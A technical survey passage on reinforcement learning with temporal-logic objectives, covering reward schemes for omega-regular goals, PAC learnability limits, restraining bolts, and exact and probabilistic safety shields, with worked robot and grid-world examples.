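A learner without a model can't search the graph, so it needs a reward. The obvious choice, a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, can favor the wrong policy because the goal depends on whether accepting transitions continue forever, not on how often they occur. Under this reward, the loop averages 0.1 per step. The ledge gives 1 per step with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5, so the agent takes the ledge and halves its probability of satisfying the goal. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement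 Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection and gives a similar example with four cells.

An older scheme from 2014 used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every omega-regular goal. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each with a "good" set and a "bad" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The scheme rewarded the good transitions of one chosen pair and penalised the bad ones.

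Hahn and colleagues show on a 2 × 2 grid that this can fail for every choice of pair. The robot has to settle in either of two goal cells and avoid the fourth cell, which is forbidden. From the start, "go" leads to one goal cell with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p, so going once and then resting always succeeds. But a reward for only one goal cell makes the robot leave the other and try again, which may take it into the forbidden cell. At p = 0.5, the robot then succeeds with probability 2/3.

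Their own scheme adds a sink to the product. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as usual. Only the sink carries a reward, so the agent maximises its probability of getting there. The simulation only has to draw a random number at each accepting transition, so the agent still needs no model. A robot on the loop would pass A infinitely often, so it reaches the sink with probability 1. A robot that takes the ledge reaches the sink with probability 0.5.

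Accepting transitions that happen before a run settles can distort this. Suppose the robot has two other options: one that satisfies the goal with probability 0.6, and a shortcut past A where each lap has a 0.001 probability of ending in the stairwell. On the shortcut, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so its probability of satisfying the goal is 0. But with ζ = 0.99, it has a 0.91 probability of reaching the sink before it falls, so the learner chooses the shortcut over the first option.

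The remedy is to raise ζ. For any policy, Hahn and colleagues prove that

satisfaction probability ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ satisfaction probability + (1 − ζ) · f

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. The learner finds an optimal policy if (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. On the shortcut, f is about 1,000 and the gap is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.9994 is safe. (The exact limit is about 0.9985.) If a lap ended in a fall only once in a million times, ζ would have to be above 0.9999985.

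A high enough ζ thus exists for every MDP, but it depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know, so a user can't tell from the theorem whether 0.99 is enough. But if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ works, at least in theory.

The experiments covered 21 models with up to 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the agent had learned. One model has two routes. The first has many accepting transitions and then a dead end, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. The second route always succeeds, so every ζ should work. But for ζ close to 0, Q-learning rated both routes about equally and chose between them at random, which satisfied the goal half the time. Its estimate for the first route fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

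Such a high ζ also delays the reward. At 0.9999, the robot passes A 10,000 times on average before it reaches the sink. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore make the reward arrive earlier. A run that has infinitely many accepting transitions enters the sink at the kth one with probability (1 − ζ)ζᵏ⁻¹. The agent can instead receive this probability as an immediate reward and continue, which amounts to discounting by ζ at accepting transitions and not at all in between. Another scheme from 2020 uses two discount factors below 1, a lower one at accepting states and a higher one elsewhere. It is also correct only for factors close enough to 1. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises methods with optimality guarantees because nobody knows how to choose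 their key parameters in practice and because they need too much data.

### Can a better reward remove the parameter?

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, no discounted reward can express even `F goal`. This holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history, because discounting makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. Another reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step, and so with probability 1 in the end. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the first route is worth 0.89 and the second 0.09, so the agent prefers the route that can fail. For any other γ and reward, there are transition probabilities that cause the same mistake.

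Average rewards do better. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the goal expresses `F goal` exactly, and one that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation expresses `G safe`. But Alur and colleagues also prove that no single reward machine over labels expresses `G F A` in all MDPs. A machine with finite memory gives almost the same average reward to a run that visits A very rarely as to a run that never visits it. So a policy that has a 0.99 probability of visiting A constantly, and otherwise never visits it, can get a higher average reward than a policy that is certain to keep visiting A but does so rarely.

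A near-optimal policy for the reward can also be useless for the goal. If each lap on the shortcut has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall, then with ζ = 0.99 the robot reaches the sink with probability 0.9999. Its reward is within 0.0001 of the best possible, but it satisfies the goal with probability 0. Alur and colleagues show that, with discounted rewards, no translation of `G safe` that simulates at most one step of the environment at a time can guarantee that near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the goal.

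### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Changing the reward cannot solve the problem completely, because part of it comes from the goal. Suppose a robot in a safe state repeats an action that leaves the state with probability p. After n steps, it is still safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of satisfying `G safe` is 1 if p = 0 but 0 if p is above 0, however small.

| p | Satisfaction probability of `G safe` | Discounted return, 1 per safe step, γ = 0.99 | Steps to see an exit with probability 95% |
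|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 99.99 | about 3 million |
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.2 | 29 |

The discounted return hardly changes between the first two rows, so a learner that confuses them loses almost no return. But the satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. However many samples a learner collects, p can be so small that the exit probably doesn't appear in them.

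This alone doesn't rule out learning, because the learner might have a better action available. Alur and colleagues therefore use two environments. In both, the robot can stay where it is or move to a second place and remain there. In the first environment, staying put is safe, but a robot in the second place leaves it with probability δ at each step, which violates the rule. In the second environment, the risk is in the starting place instead. For ε below 1/2, a policy within ε of optimal in one environment satisfies the rule with probability at most ε in the other.

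Suppose a learner is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to output at most a million bad policies. Let δ be 1 in 20 million. In either environment, the first two million steps contain no exit with probability about 0.9, so the learner usually receives the same data in both. To meet the guarantee, it would have to output mostly good policies for the first environment with probability at least 0.8, and likewise for the second, on identical data. No policy is good for both, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so no learner has a PAC guarantee for safety goals.

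Yang, Littman and Carbin independently proved a more general result in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). An LTL formula has a PAC learner if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. For example, `safe ∧ X safe` is finitary with H = 2, but `G safe`, `F goal` and the patrol goal are not finitary.

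Their basic example is `F goal`. In the start state, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, both leave the agent where it is. Until it has seen one of these exits, the agent can only guess which action is right. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. The bound holds even if the agent can try any action in any state without having to travel there.

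To extend this to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each one has an infinite run in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For example, an always-safe run satisfies `G safe`, but a violation could still follow after any number of safe steps. They then label the states of the two-action example so that one exit preserves the run's verdict and the other reverses it. This makes learning a good policy for the formula as hard as learning one for `F goal`.

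They also tested several published algorithms. For `F goal`, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. Success rates rose from 0 towards 1 as the samples increased, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't predict the success rate.

The theorem rules out calculating a sufficient sample size in advance from the number of states and actions and the desired accuracy. With enough data, these algorithms may well still learn a good policy in any given environment. Since every MDP is also an RDP, the result applies to RDPs too.

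### Weaker goals and weaker guarantees

One response is to use only finitary formulas, such as "safe for the next 100 steps". Yang and colleagues prove that efficient learning algorithms exist for these formulas, because the task reduces to earning rewards over a fixed number of steps. The 100-step formula has 100 parts in plain LTL, but other languages can express it more compactly. However, somebody has to choose the number of steps, and the formula doesn't constrain the robot after that limit. With p = 0.001, the robot stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.90 and for 1,000 steps with probability 0.37.

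Discounting avoids a sharp limit by giving later events less weight. Several authors have defined discounted versions of LTL. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the reward schemes above are PAC-learnable if their parameters stay fixed. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition for learnability. Roughly, an objective is continuous if two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same value, and computably continuous if an algorithm can calculate how long they must agree. Discounted return meets this condition, but `G safe` doesn't.

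Discounting changes the meaning of the formula. Under a discounted version of `G safe`, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe state at each step scores as nearly perfect. This is reasonable for a robot that will be scrapped after 10,000 steps, since it will probably never leave the safe state, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot always stays safe, as the original formula requires.

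Another option is to keep the formula and accept a weaker guarantee. After a given time, a 2019 algorithm for goals such as `F goal` returns a policy and a bound on how far that policy may be from optimal. In the worst case, the bound is 1, which every policy meets.

### Telling the learner more about the environment

The impossibility proofs allow p to be arbitrarily small. If the user knows a positive lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, a PAC guarantee becomes possible. Ronca and De Giacomo's bounds for learning RDPs contain a similar quantity, the degree of determinism.

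Perez and colleagues use a different parameter, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps visiting in full. T is the smallest number of steps within which the run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of such a set twice. After that, the run's past behavior is a reliable guide to what it will do forever. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies that assign one fixed action to each state. In the safe-state example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000, because the robot needs enough time to leave and settle with probability at least 0.95.

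The smallest transition probability gives an upper bound on T, but the bound is poor because it grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 740 billion steps, though the true recurrence time can be far shorter.

The ω-PAC algorithm adapts R-Max. It treats actions that it has tried fewer than k times as leading to an accepting sink, and it explores in runs of T steps from the start. It stops once it has tried every action at least k times in each state that its policy can reach within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns is within 6ε of the best satisfaction probability. The number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

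In one experiment, the agent had to visit two cells of a small grid repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, which guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues observed no run that ended with a suboptimal policy. In a second experiment, on a chain of states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

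The user still has to supply T. Someone who assumes T = 1,000 in an environment with an exit probability of one in a million has no guarantee, and probably won't be able to tell from the data that the assumption is wrong.

### Guarantees in the limit

A learner can also start with a guess and keep improving it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does this for goals of the form `F goal`. These goals are central to the general problem because every omega-regular goal reduces to reaching good end components in a product.

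Their algorithm runs in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the allowed error and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. It simulates the environment, builds a partial model and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from each state. End components can also keep the upper bounds too high. If two states lead only to each other, each one's upper bound is computed from the other's, so both can stay at 1 although neither state leads to the goal. The algorithm therefore merges each end component into one state before it computes the bounds.

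The proof has three steps:

1. At some stage, 1/2ᵏ falls below the true smallest probability. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the allowed error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal.
3. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

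After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies. This guarantee is stronger than that of a 2024 algorithm for LTL goals, which uses average rewards and guarantees only that its policies' values approach the optimum. But the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached that stage, so the result is compatible with the impossibility theorems.

A worst-case calculation of the stage isn't much use. For four states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the lower bound on the gap is about 6 · 10⁻²⁴, and the allowed error doesn't get that small until stage 78. In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each, the policy's success rate settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the dining philosophers problem, the agent had an optimal policy long before it had evidence that the policy was good, because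 the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

### Promises about the future

So far, the formula has been the whole objective. Omega-regular decision processes (ODPs), a 2023 model by Hahn and colleagues, combine formulas over infinite runs with ordinary rewards. An ODP extends an RDP by letting transitions and rewards depend on promises the agent makes about its future, as well as on the past. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a promise from a given list, such as "I will visit both labs again and again". A policy is valid only if it keeps all its promises with probability 1, and breaking one cancels any rewards collected.

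Their main example is a robot that travels between a clean and a dirty lab:

- It promises to visit both labs infinitely often.
- After passing through the dirty area, it promises to visit a decontamination station before it re-enters the clean lab. There are two stations, and the cheaper one requires a detour.
- It earns a reward for each visit to the dirty lab if it has come from the clean lab.

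One door of the clean lab has a device that can disable the robot on its first crossing. If the robot gets through, it has a shorter route and earns rewards more often. When the risk is small enough, a robot that only maximises reward tries this door. A robot that must also keep visiting both labs can't take that risk, so it uses the longer route. It still needs the reward, because otherwise it would keep postponing its visits to avoid the decontamination fees.

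Postponement can also mean that no optimal policy exists. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it works and 0 for every step it rests, and must rest infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever would earn 10 but violate the requirement. If the robot works for 50 steps and then rests forever, it earns 9.95 and meets the requirement. Working for 100 steps first earns more, and the robot can always do better by working longer before it rests. Hahn and colleagues therefore look for policies whose value is within ε of the supremum.

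To solve an ODP, they first remove the dependence on the past with the usual product. They write the promises as a universal co-Büchi automaton, which follows all its runs at once and accepts only if none of them takes a marked transition infinitely often. Each new promise starts another run, so promises are easy to collect. They then convert this automaton into an ordinary Büchi automaton and prove that standard conversion methods produce automata that are good for MDPs.

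The product with this automaton is a lexicographic problem, with two objectives in strict order. The agent first maximises the probability of keeping all its promises, then maximises the discounted reward among the policies that achieve this. Algorithms for lexicographic planning and learning already existed, so the new part is the automaton.

Solving an ODP takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the promise automaton and 2EXPTIME-complete if the promises are LTL formulas. To test whether the automata stay manageable in practice, Hahn and colleagues generated 10,000 random formulas with four basic facts each. Converting the formula to an automaton finished within ten minutes for 99.47% of them.

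| | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| States before conversion | 4.1 | 34 |
| States after conversion | 48,367 | 25.1 million |
| States after simplification | 7.0 | 320 |
| Time in seconds | 0.4 | 270 |

The intermediate automata can be enormous, but the final ones are small enough for learning. Random formulas may differ from those that designers write. The only learning task in the paper is the lab robot, which took 20 minutes to train on a laptop processor.

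The impossibility results also apply to a learner in an unknown ODP. "No return to the clean lab before decontamination" is a safety rule like `G safe`, so an agent that has followed it in every training run may still have a small, undetected probability of breaking it.

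## How can temporal-logic rules constrain an agent while it learns and acts?

An agent learning to satisfy `G safe` may break the rule thousands of times before it finds a good policy. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Designers can penalize the agent for violations, reward it for compliance through a separate monitor, or block actions that could lead to a violation. Only blocking can prevent violations from the first episode onward, and it requires the most knowledge of the environment.

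### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks the rule. For example, the rule "do not enter the restricted area before permission" has a DFA with the states "No permit yet", "Permit held" and "Rule broken". If entering without permission saves the agent time worth 12 points and the penalty is 10, the optimal policy breaks the rule.

Very large penalties can hurt learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a robot to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. With large penalties as its only protection, the robot never reached as high a reward as other versions did.

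A constrained MDP keeps the rule separate from the task. It has a cost function next to the reward function, and the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. Many algorithms maximise

return − λ · cost

and raise the weight λ while the cost is above d. If the designer charges a cost of 1 when the DFA first enters "Rule broken", the expected cost is the probability of a violation, so d = 0.05 allows violations in 5% of runs. If every step in the area without a permit costs 1, the limit means something else. One forbidden step in every run then has the same expected cost as 100 forbidden steps in 1% of runs.

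Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 200 steps has a weight of only 0.13, so an agent can meet the limit by breaking the rule late. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by giving every violation the same weight, whenever it happens.

At best, a cost limit holds on average once learning has converged. Any single run may exceed it, and the agent learns which behaviors incur costs by trying them.

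### Restraining bolts

The monitor that rewards an agent for obeying rules can have its own sensors. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) calls this monitor a restraining bolt, after the device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot senses its own position and the locations of the items and guests, while the bolt also has access to each guest's identity, age and what they have received. The bolt's rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors.

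The bolt runs the DFAs of its LTLf or LDLf formulas on its own sensor readings. It gives the robot only the current DFA states and, whenever formula φᵢ is satisfied, a reward rᵢ. The robot adds the DFA states to its observation and learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that this is enough to learn an optimal policy, but the proof has a gap. It drops the bolt's current readings from the transition probabilities, which is valid only if the robot's observation and the DFA states already determine how likely each next reading is. In the experiment, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat not to serve alcohol to. If the guests changed seats between parties, the same observation and DFA states could require different drinks.

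A bolt doesn't depend on how the agent works, so the same bolt can be used with different agents. In the video game Breakout, a bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could move its paddle and shoot learned this in a five-minute run with 4 × 6 bricks. An agent that could only move learned it in an hour-long run with 4 × 5 bricks. The party robot learned to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training always found a policy that obeyed the rule, so these results don't measure how often a bolt fails.

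A bolt does not guarantee that the agent will obey its rules, either during training or afterwards. The learned policy maximises the sum of the task's rewards and the bolt's, so it may break a rule if doing so gives a higher total. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are. A bolt's rules may also be impossible to satisfy, in which case the agent comes only as close to satisfying them as its rewards make worthwhile.

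### A shield for the restricted area

A shield blocks actions instead of pricing them. The designer computes it before training from the rule's DFA and a safety model, which lists what each action might lead to. The model needs no probabilities or rewards. Suppose the restricted area lies at the bottom of a ramp:

| Position | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | Ask | Desk, with or without permission |
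| Desk | Leave | Hall |
| Hall | Wait | Hall |
| Hall | Go to desk | Desk |
| Hall | Go to ramp | Ramp |
| Ramp | Back up | Hall, or restricted area if the robot slips |
| Ramp | Roll down | Restricted area |
| Restricted area | Leave | Hall |

The product of four positions and three DFA states has 12 pairs. Four contain "Rule broken", and the pair (restricted area, no permit yet) can't occur because entering without a permit breaks the rule, so seven pairs remain.

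The next step finds the winning region, the set of pairs from which the robot can always avoid a violation. The algorithm starts with the seven pairs and deletes any pair in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes:

1. In (ramp, no permit yet), rolling down breaks the rule and backing up might, so the algorithm deletes this pair.
2. In (hall, no permit yet), the robot can still wait or go to the desk, so the pair stays. So do all the others.

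The winning region has six pairs. The shield allows an action if all its possible results lie in this region:

| State | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Desk, no permit yet | Ask, leave | – |
| Hall, no permit yet | Wait, go to desk | Go to ramp |
| Any position, permit held | All actions | – |

The shield blocks the way to the ramp because the robot might be unable to turn back, even though standing on the ramp doesn't break the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the computation as a game in which the environment picks the worst possible result of every action.

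Their water tank example shows that a shield may have to block an action seconds before it would break a rule. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. Computing the shield took less than a second, using a game with 602 states.

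### What an exact shield guarantees

If the robot starts in the winning region and the safety model includes everything that can happen, no run breaks the rule, during learning or afterwards, and the robot always has at least one allowed action. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

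All of this depends on the model. If the designer forgets a side door from the hall, the shield lets the robot use it. If the designer adds a slip from the desk to the hall and from the hall to the ramp, both pairs without a permit drop out of the winning region, and the robot has no safe place to start. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a model of this kind unavoidable, because without one nobody can know which actions are dangerous. In practice, the work of building one deters people. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning researchers have rarely used shields, and that it takes considerable expertise to leave irrelevant detail out of a model without losing safety. It offers a toolchain for a popular family of grid worlds.

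Computing the winning region reveals conflicting rules before the robot moves. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to reach the restricted area within three steps. From the hall, asking for permission and then entering takes at least five steps, so the starting state is no longer in the winning region. The designer then has to change a rule or the environment.

A shield doesn't make the robot do its job, either. A robot that waits in the hall forever never breaks the permission rule.

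### Effects on learning

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works on a policy that has already been trained. If it is used during training, the designer has to decide whether to assign the unsafe action a penalty or the reward of the action that replaced it. In both cases, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on.

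Standard learning algorithms still converge, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. This generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, it must also keep the same probabilities throughout training.

In the grid-world experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents tended to learn faster than unshielded ones. But on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path. In one of Lenaers and van Otterlo's grids, shielding slowed learning.

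### Allowing a small risk

An exact shield blocks an action even if the chance of trouble is one in a billion. In many environments every action carries some risk, so no exact shield exists. A probabilistic shield uses a threshold instead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow action a in state s if

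P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

where P(s, a) is the highest probability of avoiding a violation for h steps if the agent starts with a and then acts as safely as possible. The number h is the horizon and θ the accepted risk.

Suppose the robot earns a reward for clearing litter from the ramp, and slips in 10% of its attempts to back up. Without a permit, the risks are:

| Position | Action | Risk within 1 step | Risk within 2 steps |
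|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Wait or go to desk | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | Go to ramp | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ramp | Back up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ramp | Roll down | 1 | 1 |

With h = 2, the shield blocks the ramp at θ = 0.05 and allows it at θ = 0.2. With h = 1 and θ = 0.05, the shield lets the robot onto the ramp, where neither action meets the threshold. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose safety probability is within κ of the highest available. With κ = 0.02, the robot can only back up.

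*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that always leaves the agent at least one action. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. Because δ is at most 1, the safest action is always allowed. With δ = 0.5 and a safest risk of 3%, the shield allows actions with risks up to 6%.

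They tested the shield on Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. They modelled the ghosts' behaviour by observing them in small mazes. The safety model left out the dots that Pac-Man collects, which cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Over 300 training episodes on a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, the share of games won rose from 4% without the shield to 84% with it. On a 27 × 25 maze with four ghosts, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent. The shield for this maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core.

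### Why a threshold at each step doesn't limit the total

With θ = 0.2, the shield lets the robot repeatedly visit the ramp without a permit. After ten such visits, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The shield accounts only for risk from the current state onward, not for risks the robot has already taken.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit an agent's total risk. In one example, an agent can take up to two optional risks of 10% each before a last step with an unavoidable risk of 10%. The total risk is 10% if it takes neither optional risk, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. If the limit is 20%, the agent may take the later optional risk only if it skipped the earlier one. The shield must therefore remember past choices, even in an MDP.

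They also prove that no shield can keep every policy within the limit without changing some policies that already meet it. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of violating the rule, and a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side, it can choose a safe action or a certain violation. A policy that chooses the violation on only one side is within the limit, but one that chooses it on both sides always breaks the rule. When the agent is on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right.

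A shield must therefore permit some risks and block others. Heck and colleagues start with an exact shield and add the risky choices that an agent proposes, one at a time, as long as the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. They can update the shield between episodes, while the agent is already at work, but updating it during an episode would void the guarantee. In the coin example, an update during an episode could permit the violation on the left in some runs and the one on the right in others.

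Their experiments compare shields on grids and a power management task. These are the results for a delivery drone that ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2:

| Shield | Probability of violation | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Exact | 0 | 21% |
| Fixed margin of risk at each step | 0.240 | 100% |
| With memory, built between episodes | 0.160 | 54% |
| With memory, built from logs | 0.200 | 66% |
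| Without memory, built from logs | 0.054 | 24% |

The fixed margin blocked nothing and failed to meet the limit. Memory made less difference in other cases. For a drone that moved at random, the shield built between episodes allowed no more than the exact shield did.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total allowed risk of a violation equally among the steps of an episode. With a limit of 5% and episodes of 100 steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.05%. The agent takes the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below this level. Otherwise the backup policy, which the agent trains to avoid violations, chooses the action.

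According to their theorem, the total risk is below the limit if the budgets add up to no more than the limit and the backup policy's risk from the start is also below it. These conditions are too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 4%, and each of the other 99 steps offers an action with a risk of 0.04%. The shield allows all of these actions, and the total risk comes to 7.7%. Their argument still proves that the total is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets, so the limit holds if the backup policy starts with no risk.

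They compared their shield with ProbShield, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In ProbShield, the agent also decides how to spread its remaining risk over the possible next states. Both methods were given the transition probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
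| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

The two values below the requirement are within the margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its larger set of actions, which makes learning harder.

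### When the observation hides the danger

In the driving example, unlike the earlier cases, the risk of an action depends on past weather as well as the current state. On a rainless day at 1 °C, the chance of damage may be 0.2 if past weather has left the road icy, 0.02 if the road is wet, or 0 if it is dry.

Suppose a shield uses only today's observation and blocks driving if the risk is above 5%. Among days with the same observation, one in ten is icy, with a risk of 20%, and the rest are wet, with a risk of 2%. The average risk is 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.038, so the shield allows driving on all of them, even though the risk on icy days is four times the limit. A shield based on the worst-case risk would block driving on the wet days too.

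Adding the rule's DFA doesn't help. The DFA for "never damage the car" only records whether damage has happened, not whether the road is icy. The shield has to track the RDP's own automaton as well, so its states are triples:

(observation, automaton state of the RDP, state of the rule's DFA)

In this product, "icy" and "wet" are different states, so the shield blocks driving when the road is icy and allows it when the road is wet. The constructions above apply unchanged.

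The repair depends on the automaton being accurate. If an agent learned the automaton from records without icy drives, it may have merged "icy" with "wet", and the shield will use the wrong risk.

### Shielding with hidden states

In a POMDP, the agent can't always work out the state from its history. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) therefore tracks the set of states the agent could be in. Suppose the desk grants permission by radio and the robot can't tell whether the message arrived. After asking, the robot might or might not have a permit, so the shield blocks the ramp until an observation, such as a green light, rules out "No permit yet".

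The update needs only the list of possible transitions. Since the rule must hold with certainty, a state with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with 99%. For rules about avoiding bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. Tracking sets of possible states requires more computation, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets. If the designer knows the RDP's automaton, the set never contains more than one automaton state.

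Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks with up to several thousand states. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute. The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the tasks. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
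|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield taught the agents to avoid most, but not all, of the actions it had blocked. The shield also often sped up learning. In an obstacle course, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In a pursuit task, where the shield rarely blocked anything, it made little difference. Agents moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of attempts without it and 8% with it.

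### Learning the safety model

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them as it learns. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. The agent counts how often each one occurs and computes an interval for its probability. A robust shield uses the worst values in the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

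A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. On the ramp, the robot slips 10% of the time, and the limit is 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on estimation error, the robot needs about 265 attempts at backing up before the 99% confidence interval for its slip rate lies below the limit. The robust shield never allows the robot onto the ramp without a permit, whereas the optimistic shield does, and the robot slips about 26 times while collecting this data.

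The robot can ask for permission first and then practise on the ramp without breaking the rule, because the ramp is just as slippery with a permit as without one. This approach doesn't work for a rule against falling off a cliff, and it may not work in an RDP, where the past can change how slippery the ramp is.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives PAC guarantees for shields built from learned models. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the method needs a lower bound on their probabilities, for the same reason as with `G safe` in the previous section.

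Goodall and Belardinelli's method can also estimate the model. Their guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A| · |S| / δ)

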